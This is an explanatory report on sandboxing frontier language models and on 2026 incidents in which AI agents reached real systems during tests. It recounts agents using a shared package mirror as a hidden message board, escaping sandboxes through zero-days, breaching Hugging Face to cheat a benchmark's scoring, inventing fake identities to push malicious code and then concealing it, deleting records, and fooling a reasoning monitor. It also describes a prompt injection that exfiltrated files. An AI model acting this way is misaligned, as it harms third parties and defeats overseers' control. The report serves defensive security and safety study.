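# Sandboxing of frontier language models: current practice and whether it will become standard

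## What does it mean to sandbox a language model?

Sandboxing a language model means running it, and the code it writes, in a restricted computing environment that limits which files, machines, networks and credentials they can reach. Security engineers have used sandboxes for decades to run programs they do not trust. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, use sandboxes because these models now write and run programs. Isolation means the technical separation of the sandbox from its host machine, other systems and the internet. Containment includes isolation, along with the monitoring, shutdown and response that deal with failures of isolation.

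The problem of confining a program is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program on private data so that it could pass nothing to anyone except its caller. He listed ways it might leak data: it could write a file for its owner to collect, hide data in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read a signal from the slowdown. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would stop all of these, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical". From the early 2000s, writers on AI risk debated "AI boxing", or whether people could keep a hypothetical superhuman AI on a sealed machine, with only a text channel to a human, and still get any use out of it. Much of that debate was about whether the AI could persuade the human to release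 it. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the boxed AI in text conversations and reported that he had talked some of his gatekeepers into letting it out. Developers later gave their models command lines, browsers and accounts, because a model with tools is far more useful than one without, and sandboxing became an engineering question about which connections to allow.

### The model, the harness and the tools

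A language model takes in text (often images too) and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or browser, that works through many steps without a person directing each one. The harness is the software that connects the model to the tools and carries out the actions the model requests.

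*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a shell command to list a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call.

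A language model usually runs outside the sandbox, on servers full of AI chips, and its commands take effect inside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built its testing framework Inspect this way. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in. AISI acknowledges that this leaves a weak point, because Inspect has to read whatever comes back, and an agent might one day craft output that attacks Inspect.

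Some designs put the harness inside the sandbox as well. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally kept the harness, the session log and the model's generated code in a single container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) explains that this put the generated code next to the credentials. A prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads) could expose them just by getting the model to inspect its own environment. The engineers moved the harness out of the container and made the credentials inaccessible from the sandbox. The median delay before the first response also fell by roughly 60%, because sessions that didn't need a container no longer waited for one.

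A sandbox restricts a tool only if the harness runs the tool inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, while tools that users connect from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore run in a sandbox and still have several tools that are not sandboxed. Besides improving security, a controlled environment makes failures easier to diagnose and undo, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around models.

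### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a Python web application.

The first tool calls read files. The harness has either copied the project into the sandbox or given the sandbox access to the project folder. The file boundary determines what else the agent can read, which should not include the folder where the developer keeps passwords and keys. Write access to the host is more dangerous than it looks, because an agent could rewrite the configuration file that sets the privileges of the next run. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the Inspect manual, gives this as the reason Inspect by default blocks shared folders that allow such access.

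Next the agent installs a package, a piece of published code that the application depends on. The installer has to fetch it from a public registry, so the network boundary applies. The installer may also run the package author's code during installation, which brings a program into the sandbox that neither the developer nor the model wrote. The process boundary limits what that program can access, but only if it covers the processes the installer starts as well as the installer itself. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in which the restrictions extend to every script and subprocess that a command starts.

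Then the agent runs the tests, and the machine executes code that the model just wrote. The process boundary isolates that code from other programs on the host. It can also cap resources. A sample configuration in AISI's manual limits the sandbox to one processor and half a gigabyte of memory, so a runaway test can't use more than that.

The tests still fail, and the agent opens a web page to read the package's documentation. Whether the sandbox's network rules apply depends on the tool it uses. They apply to a download command run in the sandbox's shell, but not to a ready-made search or page-reading tool that runs on the model provider's servers, as some may. *Isolation Levels*, from the manual of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, advises users to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. The page may also contain a prompt injection. The sandbox limits the damage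 if the model follows the injected instructions, but does not prevent the model from following them.

To deliver the fix, the agent must upload it to a code-hosting service, which requires a credential. Anything running in the sandbox, including the newly installed package, can read any secret kept there. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the real credential in a proxy, an intermediary server outside the sandbox. The sandbox holds a substitute that works only with the proxy, which checks that the upload goes to the permitted branch of the project and then attaches the real credential. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, uses a stricter variant. The machine holds a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential only for named destinations. The proxy also blocks traffic in which the placeholder or the real credential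 appears anywhere else.

Network and file system restrictions depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any keys it finds, and one with unrestricted file system access can tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Kinds of isolation, by strength and cost

Shayon (2026) complains in *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* that people call nearly everything in this area "isolated", although the barriers fail in quite different ways. A good first question is which kernel the agent's code uses. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and code that takes it over controls everything else on the machine.

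| Kind | What separates the agent's code from the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions on a process | Rules that the host's kernel enforces on one program and its offspring | Almost no delay, but someone has to get the rules right |
| Container | A separate view of files and processes, on the host's own kernel | Preparing an image of the software; a short start-up |
| Container with a substitute kernel (gVisor) | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, that intercepts requests to the real one | Slower file access; some programs misbehave |
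| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own kernel | Longer start-up, reserved memory, often no access to AI chips |
| Physically disconnected machine | No network link at all | People must carry in everything beforehand |

The lighter kinds of sandbox remain in use because they are fast. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool that restricts single processes, is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, on the grounds that building a container for a 50-millisecond Python call is disproportionate. This argument is much weaker for longer work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare system, puts gVisor's overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Firecracker, a program for running stripped-down virtual machines ("microVMs"), boots one in the low hundreds of milliseconds,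 according to *Tracekit Box*. That startup delay is negligible for an agent that works for an hour, but it might matter in a training run made up of a great many short attempts.

Sandboxing also has less obvious drawbacks. None of the stronger barriers on METR's platform can pass an AI chip through to the sandbox, so any part of a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. As a result, the tasks most like AI research tend to get weaker isolation. METR suggests compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approval. Logging can also slow a sandbox more than the isolation does. In one of METR's microVM configurations, where each program must be logged before it starts, a loop that launched programs one after another managed about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without the wait. Finally, a virtual machine hides the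 host from the agent, but it also hides the agent's activity from the host. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that corporate customers complained because they could not use their security software to monitor the agent inside.

The best-supported claim about sandbox strength is that virtual machines isolate an agent more strongly than containers do. Containers share the host's kernel, so a bug in it exposes every container on the host, whereas an agent in a virtual machine must break the software that runs the machine before it can reach the host. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, relies on that argument but does not rank Seatbelt, Apple's mechanism for restricting a process. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but enforces a specific policy within it, so its ranking depends on the attacker one has in mind.

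A place in the table also guarantees little against a model that is good at hacking. AISI warns Inspect's users not to rely on giving the agent an account without administrator rights, because a capable model may obtain those rights inside its container. Bruce Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester of GPT-5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine will not hold a modern, cyber-capable agent, since even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display gives it more to attack. Anthropic's experience sounds more reassuring, because the virtual-machine software and gVisor in its products had been dependable and the part that failed was a proxy that its own engineers wrote. The two reports are compatible, since Anthropic was describing products in service up to May 2026, while the tester was looking at what a model specialised in hacking can do to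 a standard virtual machine.

A physically disconnected ("air-gapped") machine removes the network path altogether but takes more preparation. AISI tells users in its manual to store every software image on the machine in advance and to download Inspect's supporting tools while still online. The model also has to run inside the air-gapped environment, because testers cannot reach it over the internet, as most do with frontier models. This is practical for developers testing their own models and for anyone testing a model with public weights.

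### Outbound access and shared services

Outbound access is the set of network connections that a sandbox may open to the outside. The usual advice is to begin with none, although few useful agents can work that way. METR's platform blocks outbound access by default, as does the configuration that Inspect generates for its containers. A custom Inspect configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and the container software allows outbound internet access by default, so users who supply their own configuration have to add the restriction back.

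Most developers then make specific exceptions with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else blocked. In the bug-fix example, the list might contain the addresses of the public Python registry and its file store, which is the example METR gives. An allowlist lets the agent use everything a permitted site can do, and many sites accept uploads. Anthropic came to think of an allowlist as a "capability grant" after an outside researcher showed that files could leave its desktop agent through an approved address, that of Anthropic's own programming interface, which the product needs in order to work. Hidden instructions in a file led the model to upload other files there using an attacker's account key, and the proxy let them pass because it checked only the destination.

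A package mirror reduces the sandbox's network access further. It is a local copy of a public registry, so the sandbox can install software from one internal server without connecting to the internet. But if the mirror fetches new packages on demand, it is connected to both the sandbox and the internet, and an agent that takes control of it gains internet access. Even without a break-in, a server that many sandboxes can write to lets one leave data for another, much like the shared files on Lampson's list. Lampson's second rule is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined as well. This applies to the mirror, and also to a shared cache, a logging server, or the proxy that holds the credentials, so each must be inside the sandbox boundary unless there are good grounds to trust it.

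### Three axes: tooling, host and network

AISI's August 2025 toolkit came with a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to or compromising the host machine. Network isolation controls how the model interacts with external systems, including the internet.

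The scheme is useful because the three axes can vary separately. A model whose only tool is a calculator runs no code of its own and needs little host isolation. A model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers measure hacking ability, needs a full set of tools, so containment has to come from the other two axes. AISI supplied software for different levels of risk, from ordinary containers on one machine to full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Its wider engineering playbook, published in June 2026, kept the principle of "matching containment to the risk of the work".

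Credentials fit the scheme poorly, because a stolen key can cause harm over a connection that the network rules allow, without any attack on the host. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which describes a commercial sandbox for coding agents, gives credentials their own layer, alongside layers for the virtual machine, the network, the container software and the working folder. All of these schemes describe what an agent can reach, and as METR writes, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." For example, an agent with permission to edit a database can still ruin it.

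### Containing actions and protecting weights

A sandbox protects everything outside it from what the agent does, and is easy to confuse with the measures developers take to protect their models from theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's filters or monitoring. To keep foreign intelligence services, criminal groups and dishonest employees from stealing the weights, developers control who can log in to the servers that store them and how much data can leave.

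A model's weights are usually stored on the servers that run it, and the sandbox is elsewhere. An agent that escapes the sandbox therefore reaches the sandbox's host but gets no closer to its own weights. An outside tester who uses a model over the internet does not have the weights at all. However, when a developer runs agents on its own internal network, a badly confined agent could in principle reach the servers that store the weights and copy the files out.

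The difference matters most for open models. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, distinguishes closed models, which outsiders can reach only through controlled interfaces, from open models, whose weights anyone may download. Open weights no longer need protection from theft, but the developer also cannot require a sandbox. Whoever downloads the model chooses the harness and decides whether to sandbox it.

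### Four settings

RUSI also separates a model from the systems built on it, since one model can underlie many systems with different risks. A company may therefore run the same model behind several barriers in one part of the company and behind almost none in another. Practice differs across four settings.

In evaluation, a developer or outside tester gives the model tasks to find out what it can do or is inclined to do. Testers sometimes switch off the filters that block misuse in released products, and some tests invite the behaviour that a sandbox exists to stop. AISI, for example, asks agents to break out of a sandbox in some of its evaluations. In 2026, models reached real outside systems during evaluations.

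Training now needs sandboxes because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. If the task is programming, each attempt runs code that no person has read. Shayon lists such pipelines among the main uses of sandboxes today. There are so many attempts that even milliseconds of start-up time matter. If an attempt scores well by exploiting a gap in the sandbox, training can also reinforce that behaviour, a risk that evaluation doesn't carry.

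Internal use means that the developer's own staff use models in their work, often before release. These models can have very broad access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service had become routine, though it would have rejected the idea out of hand a year earlier.

In deployed products, what the sandbox protects depends on where it runs. When Claude runs code for a user of Anthropic's chat website, it uses a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, which protects the company's infrastructure and keeps customers' data separate. On a laptop, a coding agent works among the owner's files, so the sandbox has to protect the owner.

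## How did models reach real systems during tests in 2026?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In a test at AISI, agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. In most of these tests, the testers turned off the model's misuse filters to find out what it could do without them, and gave the agent a hard hacking task to work on alone, sometimes for more than a day. The task was often a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent has to break into a target machine and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof.

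The sandbox therefore had to prevent harm that filters would help prevent in a product. OpenAI's tests had a network boundary, but the models broke through it. Anthropic thought its tests had one too, but the machines were online by mistake. AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a way out through the package service

Agents that OpenAI was testing left a sandbox that had no direct connection to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets.

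OpenAI intended the boundary to be conventional, according to its technical report of August 26. Each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell, a browser and a package installer. The containers installed software through a package mirror that OpenAI hosted on its own network using JFrog's Artifactory software. Some runs could also load web pages through a centrally controlled cache. But many containers used the same mirror with the same credential, and the mirror could connect to the internet.

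The first signs of trouble came in training, when an agent received a spreadsheet task on May 8 that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to make the mirror fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file on the mirror. On May 12 another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the mirror asking someone to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board for agents in separate containers. They didn't need to hack anything, because the shared credential also let them write to the mirror. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access.

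A month later, on June 26, the agents gained administrator rights over the mirror through a previously unknown flaw. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and as a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

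The activity continued until July 4, when the agents' traffic overwhelmed the mirror and crashed it. Staff who investigated the outage found the administrator-level compromise, took the mirror offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

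The agents were online again within about a day. On July 8 they reached a public web page and set up a new message board, this time using folder names. On July 9 one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. A second agent did the same and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the connection. That agent then got out through the mirror, the one exception to those rules, by using another previously unknown flaw (a "zero-day").

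On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. From July 11 agents used such credentials, together with flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, to run their own commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters. They ran code on 41 of its production "workers", the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used someone's account at another company for storage and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal to use as a relay.

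The known damage was small compared with what an intruder with the same access but different aims could have done. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets with apparent links to hacking benchmarks (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or published software.

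Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, and stopped it. It announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and informed law enforcement. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity-related activity around the mirror. This was separate activity, in which agents had escaped a container and gained administrator control of an OpenAI cluster. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same event. OpenAI's first public account, on July 21, credited its own security team with discovering the activity (OpenAI, 2026). That description fits the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and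 published a notice about it by then.

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the breach to raise a useful alert. Its responders had seen the message board 22 days before that alert, and one of its teams had seen agents on the internet nearly eight weeks before it. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The detection tools worked on June 27 and July 5, but the staff who received the alerts treated them first as a local nuisance and then as an outage. They fixed the flaws they could see, but the agents still had the incentive and the tendency to look for others.

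Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's July statement and Hugging Face's reconstruction both describe an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded instead from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Within hours of setting up the July message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They expected the software to also check that they had used the intended flaw, although METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so they spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate. About 1,200 agents used the board,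 and roughly 700 joined the attack.

METR has the better evidence on this point because it could read the agents' written reasoning from those days. But OpenAI set the dates, the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope, and there was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The most useful finding for sandbox design is that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A developer that considers only the barrier between the sandbox and the internet will miss this, because the cooperation began on a server inside OpenAI's own network.

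Impossible tasks also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever answered correctly, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Training had also strengthened the tendency to look for workarounds. OpenAI found that during one of the runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in ways that were out of bounds, and that this sometimes earned a reward. That model was an internal research prototype trained for persistence. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

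In two cases earlier in the year, a model also got past its intended limits. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model was told to escape its sandbox and message the researcher in charge. An early version succeeded, reaching the open internet from a system meant to reach only a few services, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

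The other case, which drew press attention in March, involved ROME, an agent model from a team affiliated with Alibaba. A cloud firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers, and the developers traced it to the agent. ROME had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, though it had not been instructed to do either. Like the May events at OpenAI, this happened during training.

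### Anthropic, Meta and Google: machines left online by mistake

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began on July 23 to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. It halted all cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had identified six runs in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It notified the organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

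All six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. The environments were meant to be completely cut off from the internet, and the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models didn't have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, and they used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, against the systems they found.

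The most serious harm came from four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company that shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real website, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records.

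In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

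The earliest of these runs took place in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not detected the intrusions themselves. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The July review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff found it in August, when they came across more runs with internet access while collecting transcripts for METR. In this incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

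Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for possible traces of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence that there were only four, because the earlier review had also seemed thorough until the fourth incident turned up, and because Claude belongs to the model family under investigation.

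Meta's case became public within a week of Anthropic's. On August 5 Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company in a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model, Muse Spark, internet access, according to the statement reproduced in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would issue a full retrospective.

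In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May, during another test by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes the test as apparently misconfigured and says the models reportedly retrieved no information. Before this disclosure, Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

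All of these mistakes came from one supplier. Because three developers shared much the same source of error, the mistakes are little evidence of how often testers in general leave a sandbox open. They show how far one error can spread when several developers use the same outside firm and none of them checks the connection. In Anthropic's case, a simple test before the first run of whether the machines could reach the internet would probably have caught the error.

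### The UK AI Security Institute: an open connection by design

AISI's incident began with a comparison of two cyber ranges, one established and one new. Its staff ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. By AISI's classification, host isolation was strong, because virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but there was no network isolation. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters.

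According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and July 28. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on the code-hosting platform GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent. As with OpenAI's message board, but on a smaller scale, one agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

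Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had terminated every run and isolated the machines. The agents had been active for about three days by then, because AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. The institute published its account on August 4.

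AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, though it says some had a limited effect. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

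The virtual-machine boundary held, which suggests that AISI chose a suitable one. But no agent tried to break out, so the incident hardly tested the boundary's strength. An agent that already has internet access has little reason to try. AISI misjudged the risk of giving agents that access. It had considered open access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. The prompt did not tell the agents to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task using only the targets and actions the test permitted. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and behaved the same way.

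### Operational failure or misalignment?

The companies first had to explain whether their tests or their models were at fault, and Anthropic's answer changed over the summer. In July it judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A model is misaligned, roughly, when it acts in ways that its developers did not want and would not approve. Anthropic argued that its models had done what the exercise asked. Their prompt contained a false statement, they treated real systems as part of the simulation, and the newest model stopped when it identified its mistake.

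By the end of August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to poor operational security, and also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In the same document, it admitted that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of defence.

In September Anthropic withdrew part of its first account, writing that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when that could cause harm.

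The September interpretation rests mainly on resampling experiments, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack at much the same rate. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore understand the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it interpreted what it saw.

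Not all the other models fit this pattern. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. Its original behaviour looks more like carelessness about permission than self-deception, and clearer instructions might well have prevented it. In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but that decision was partly luck, since the model carried on in most of the reruns.

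Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection made the harm possible, but the models' conduct explains why they used it to attack real companies. In the dispute over which mattered more, AISI's incident supports the emphasis on conduct, because the same model, Mythos 5, behaved badly in a different organisation's test where nobody had connected the machines by accident. However, AISI's evidence on how far the agents understood that their actions were real is mixed. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence, because METR found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face while recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, and OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned. Operational failure alone can no longer explain the incidents as a group, although it explains much of what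 went wrong with Opus 4.7.

It is unclear how far this behaviour extends beyond such tests. Anthropic simulated this kind of misconfigured challenge, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was a simulation, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that adding the harness and instructions from its Codex product could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test to less than 1% of the original rate. Both companies were testing their own models after an embarrassing incident, but hacking exercises with reduced safeguards plausibly bring out much more of this behaviour than ordinary use does.

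Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on but would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's written claims that it was in a simulation. A sandbox can avoid this weakness, because a network rule that refuses a connection works regardless of what the model writes.

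### The cases by cause

Public reactions have often treated these cases as the same. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described models' "successful efforts" to gain unauthorised internet access across several test environments, and rejected "misconfigurations" as an excuse. The criticism of the companies is reasonable, but "successful efforts" fits OpenAI's case much better than Meta's, where internet access was already available. Each cause calls for a different remedy. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped Anthropic, for example, and AISI already knew about its connection, so checking for an accidental one would not have helped.

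ROME is the hardest case to classify. Its developers described the activity as outside the intended sandbox, but if the model could simply open an outbound connection, it may have been restricted only by a loose rule rather than a barrier. Unless otherwise noted, the delays in the table run from the first known harmful action to when the tester noticed.

| Cause | Case | What failed | Delay | Known harm |
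|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary broken | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | A shared package service with a previously unknown flaw | 8 days from the start of the breach; nearly 8 weeks from the first sighting of forbidden internet access | Production servers and credentials compromised; five customer datasets opened |
| Boundary broken, on instruction | Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April | A restriction to a few permitted services | None to speak of, since the model emailed the researcher | Details of the method posted publicly |
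| Boundary broken or too loose | ROME (Alibaba-affiliated), reported in March | Control of outbound connections in training | Unknown | Computing power diverted to cryptocurrency mining |
| Boundary missing by mistake | Anthropic, four incidents from January onwards | Irregular's test environments, left online | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three; about 7 months for the fourth | Data and credentials taken, records deleted, malicious package run on 15 systems |
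| Boundary missing by mistake | Meta, disclosed in August | An Irregular test environment, left online | Unknown | One company hacked |
| Boundary missing by mistake | Google, May | An Irregular test, apparently misconfigured | About 4 months until public confirmation | Three companies' servers entered; reportedly no information retrieved |
| Boundary open by choice | AISI, July | The judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk | About 3 days | No resulting real-world harm found |

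## How are models isolated during testing and training now?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all announced stricter isolation since the incidents of summer 2026. Earlier set-ups tended to rely on one boundary, whereas the new ones use several independent protections, so that the failure of one does not cause harm (defence in depth). OpenAI designed its new research environment on the assumption that agents may take over a sandbox, a supporting service or a whole machine, possibly through flaws that nobody has found yet.

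The changes interrupted research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it responded to the Hugging Face breach by pausing all research-cluster work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28. Anthropic paused outside testers' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

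### Stronger sandboxes for risky code

Until July, OpenAI ran each test or training attempt in its own container. It now requires a virtual-machine sandbox for any model-written code that it considers high-risk or untrusted. It also requires stronger isolation for software that a model's output could compromise, which presumably includes the programs that score answers. AISI had acknowledged the same weakness in Inspect.

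The strictest rules apply to GPT-6 Astra, models specialised in hacking, and all other hacking-related work. OpenAI puts Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. On August 18, some Astra training and testing met the new standard, but OpenAI was keeping "a significant number" of workloads paused until its engineers had moved them, starting with safety and alignment work.

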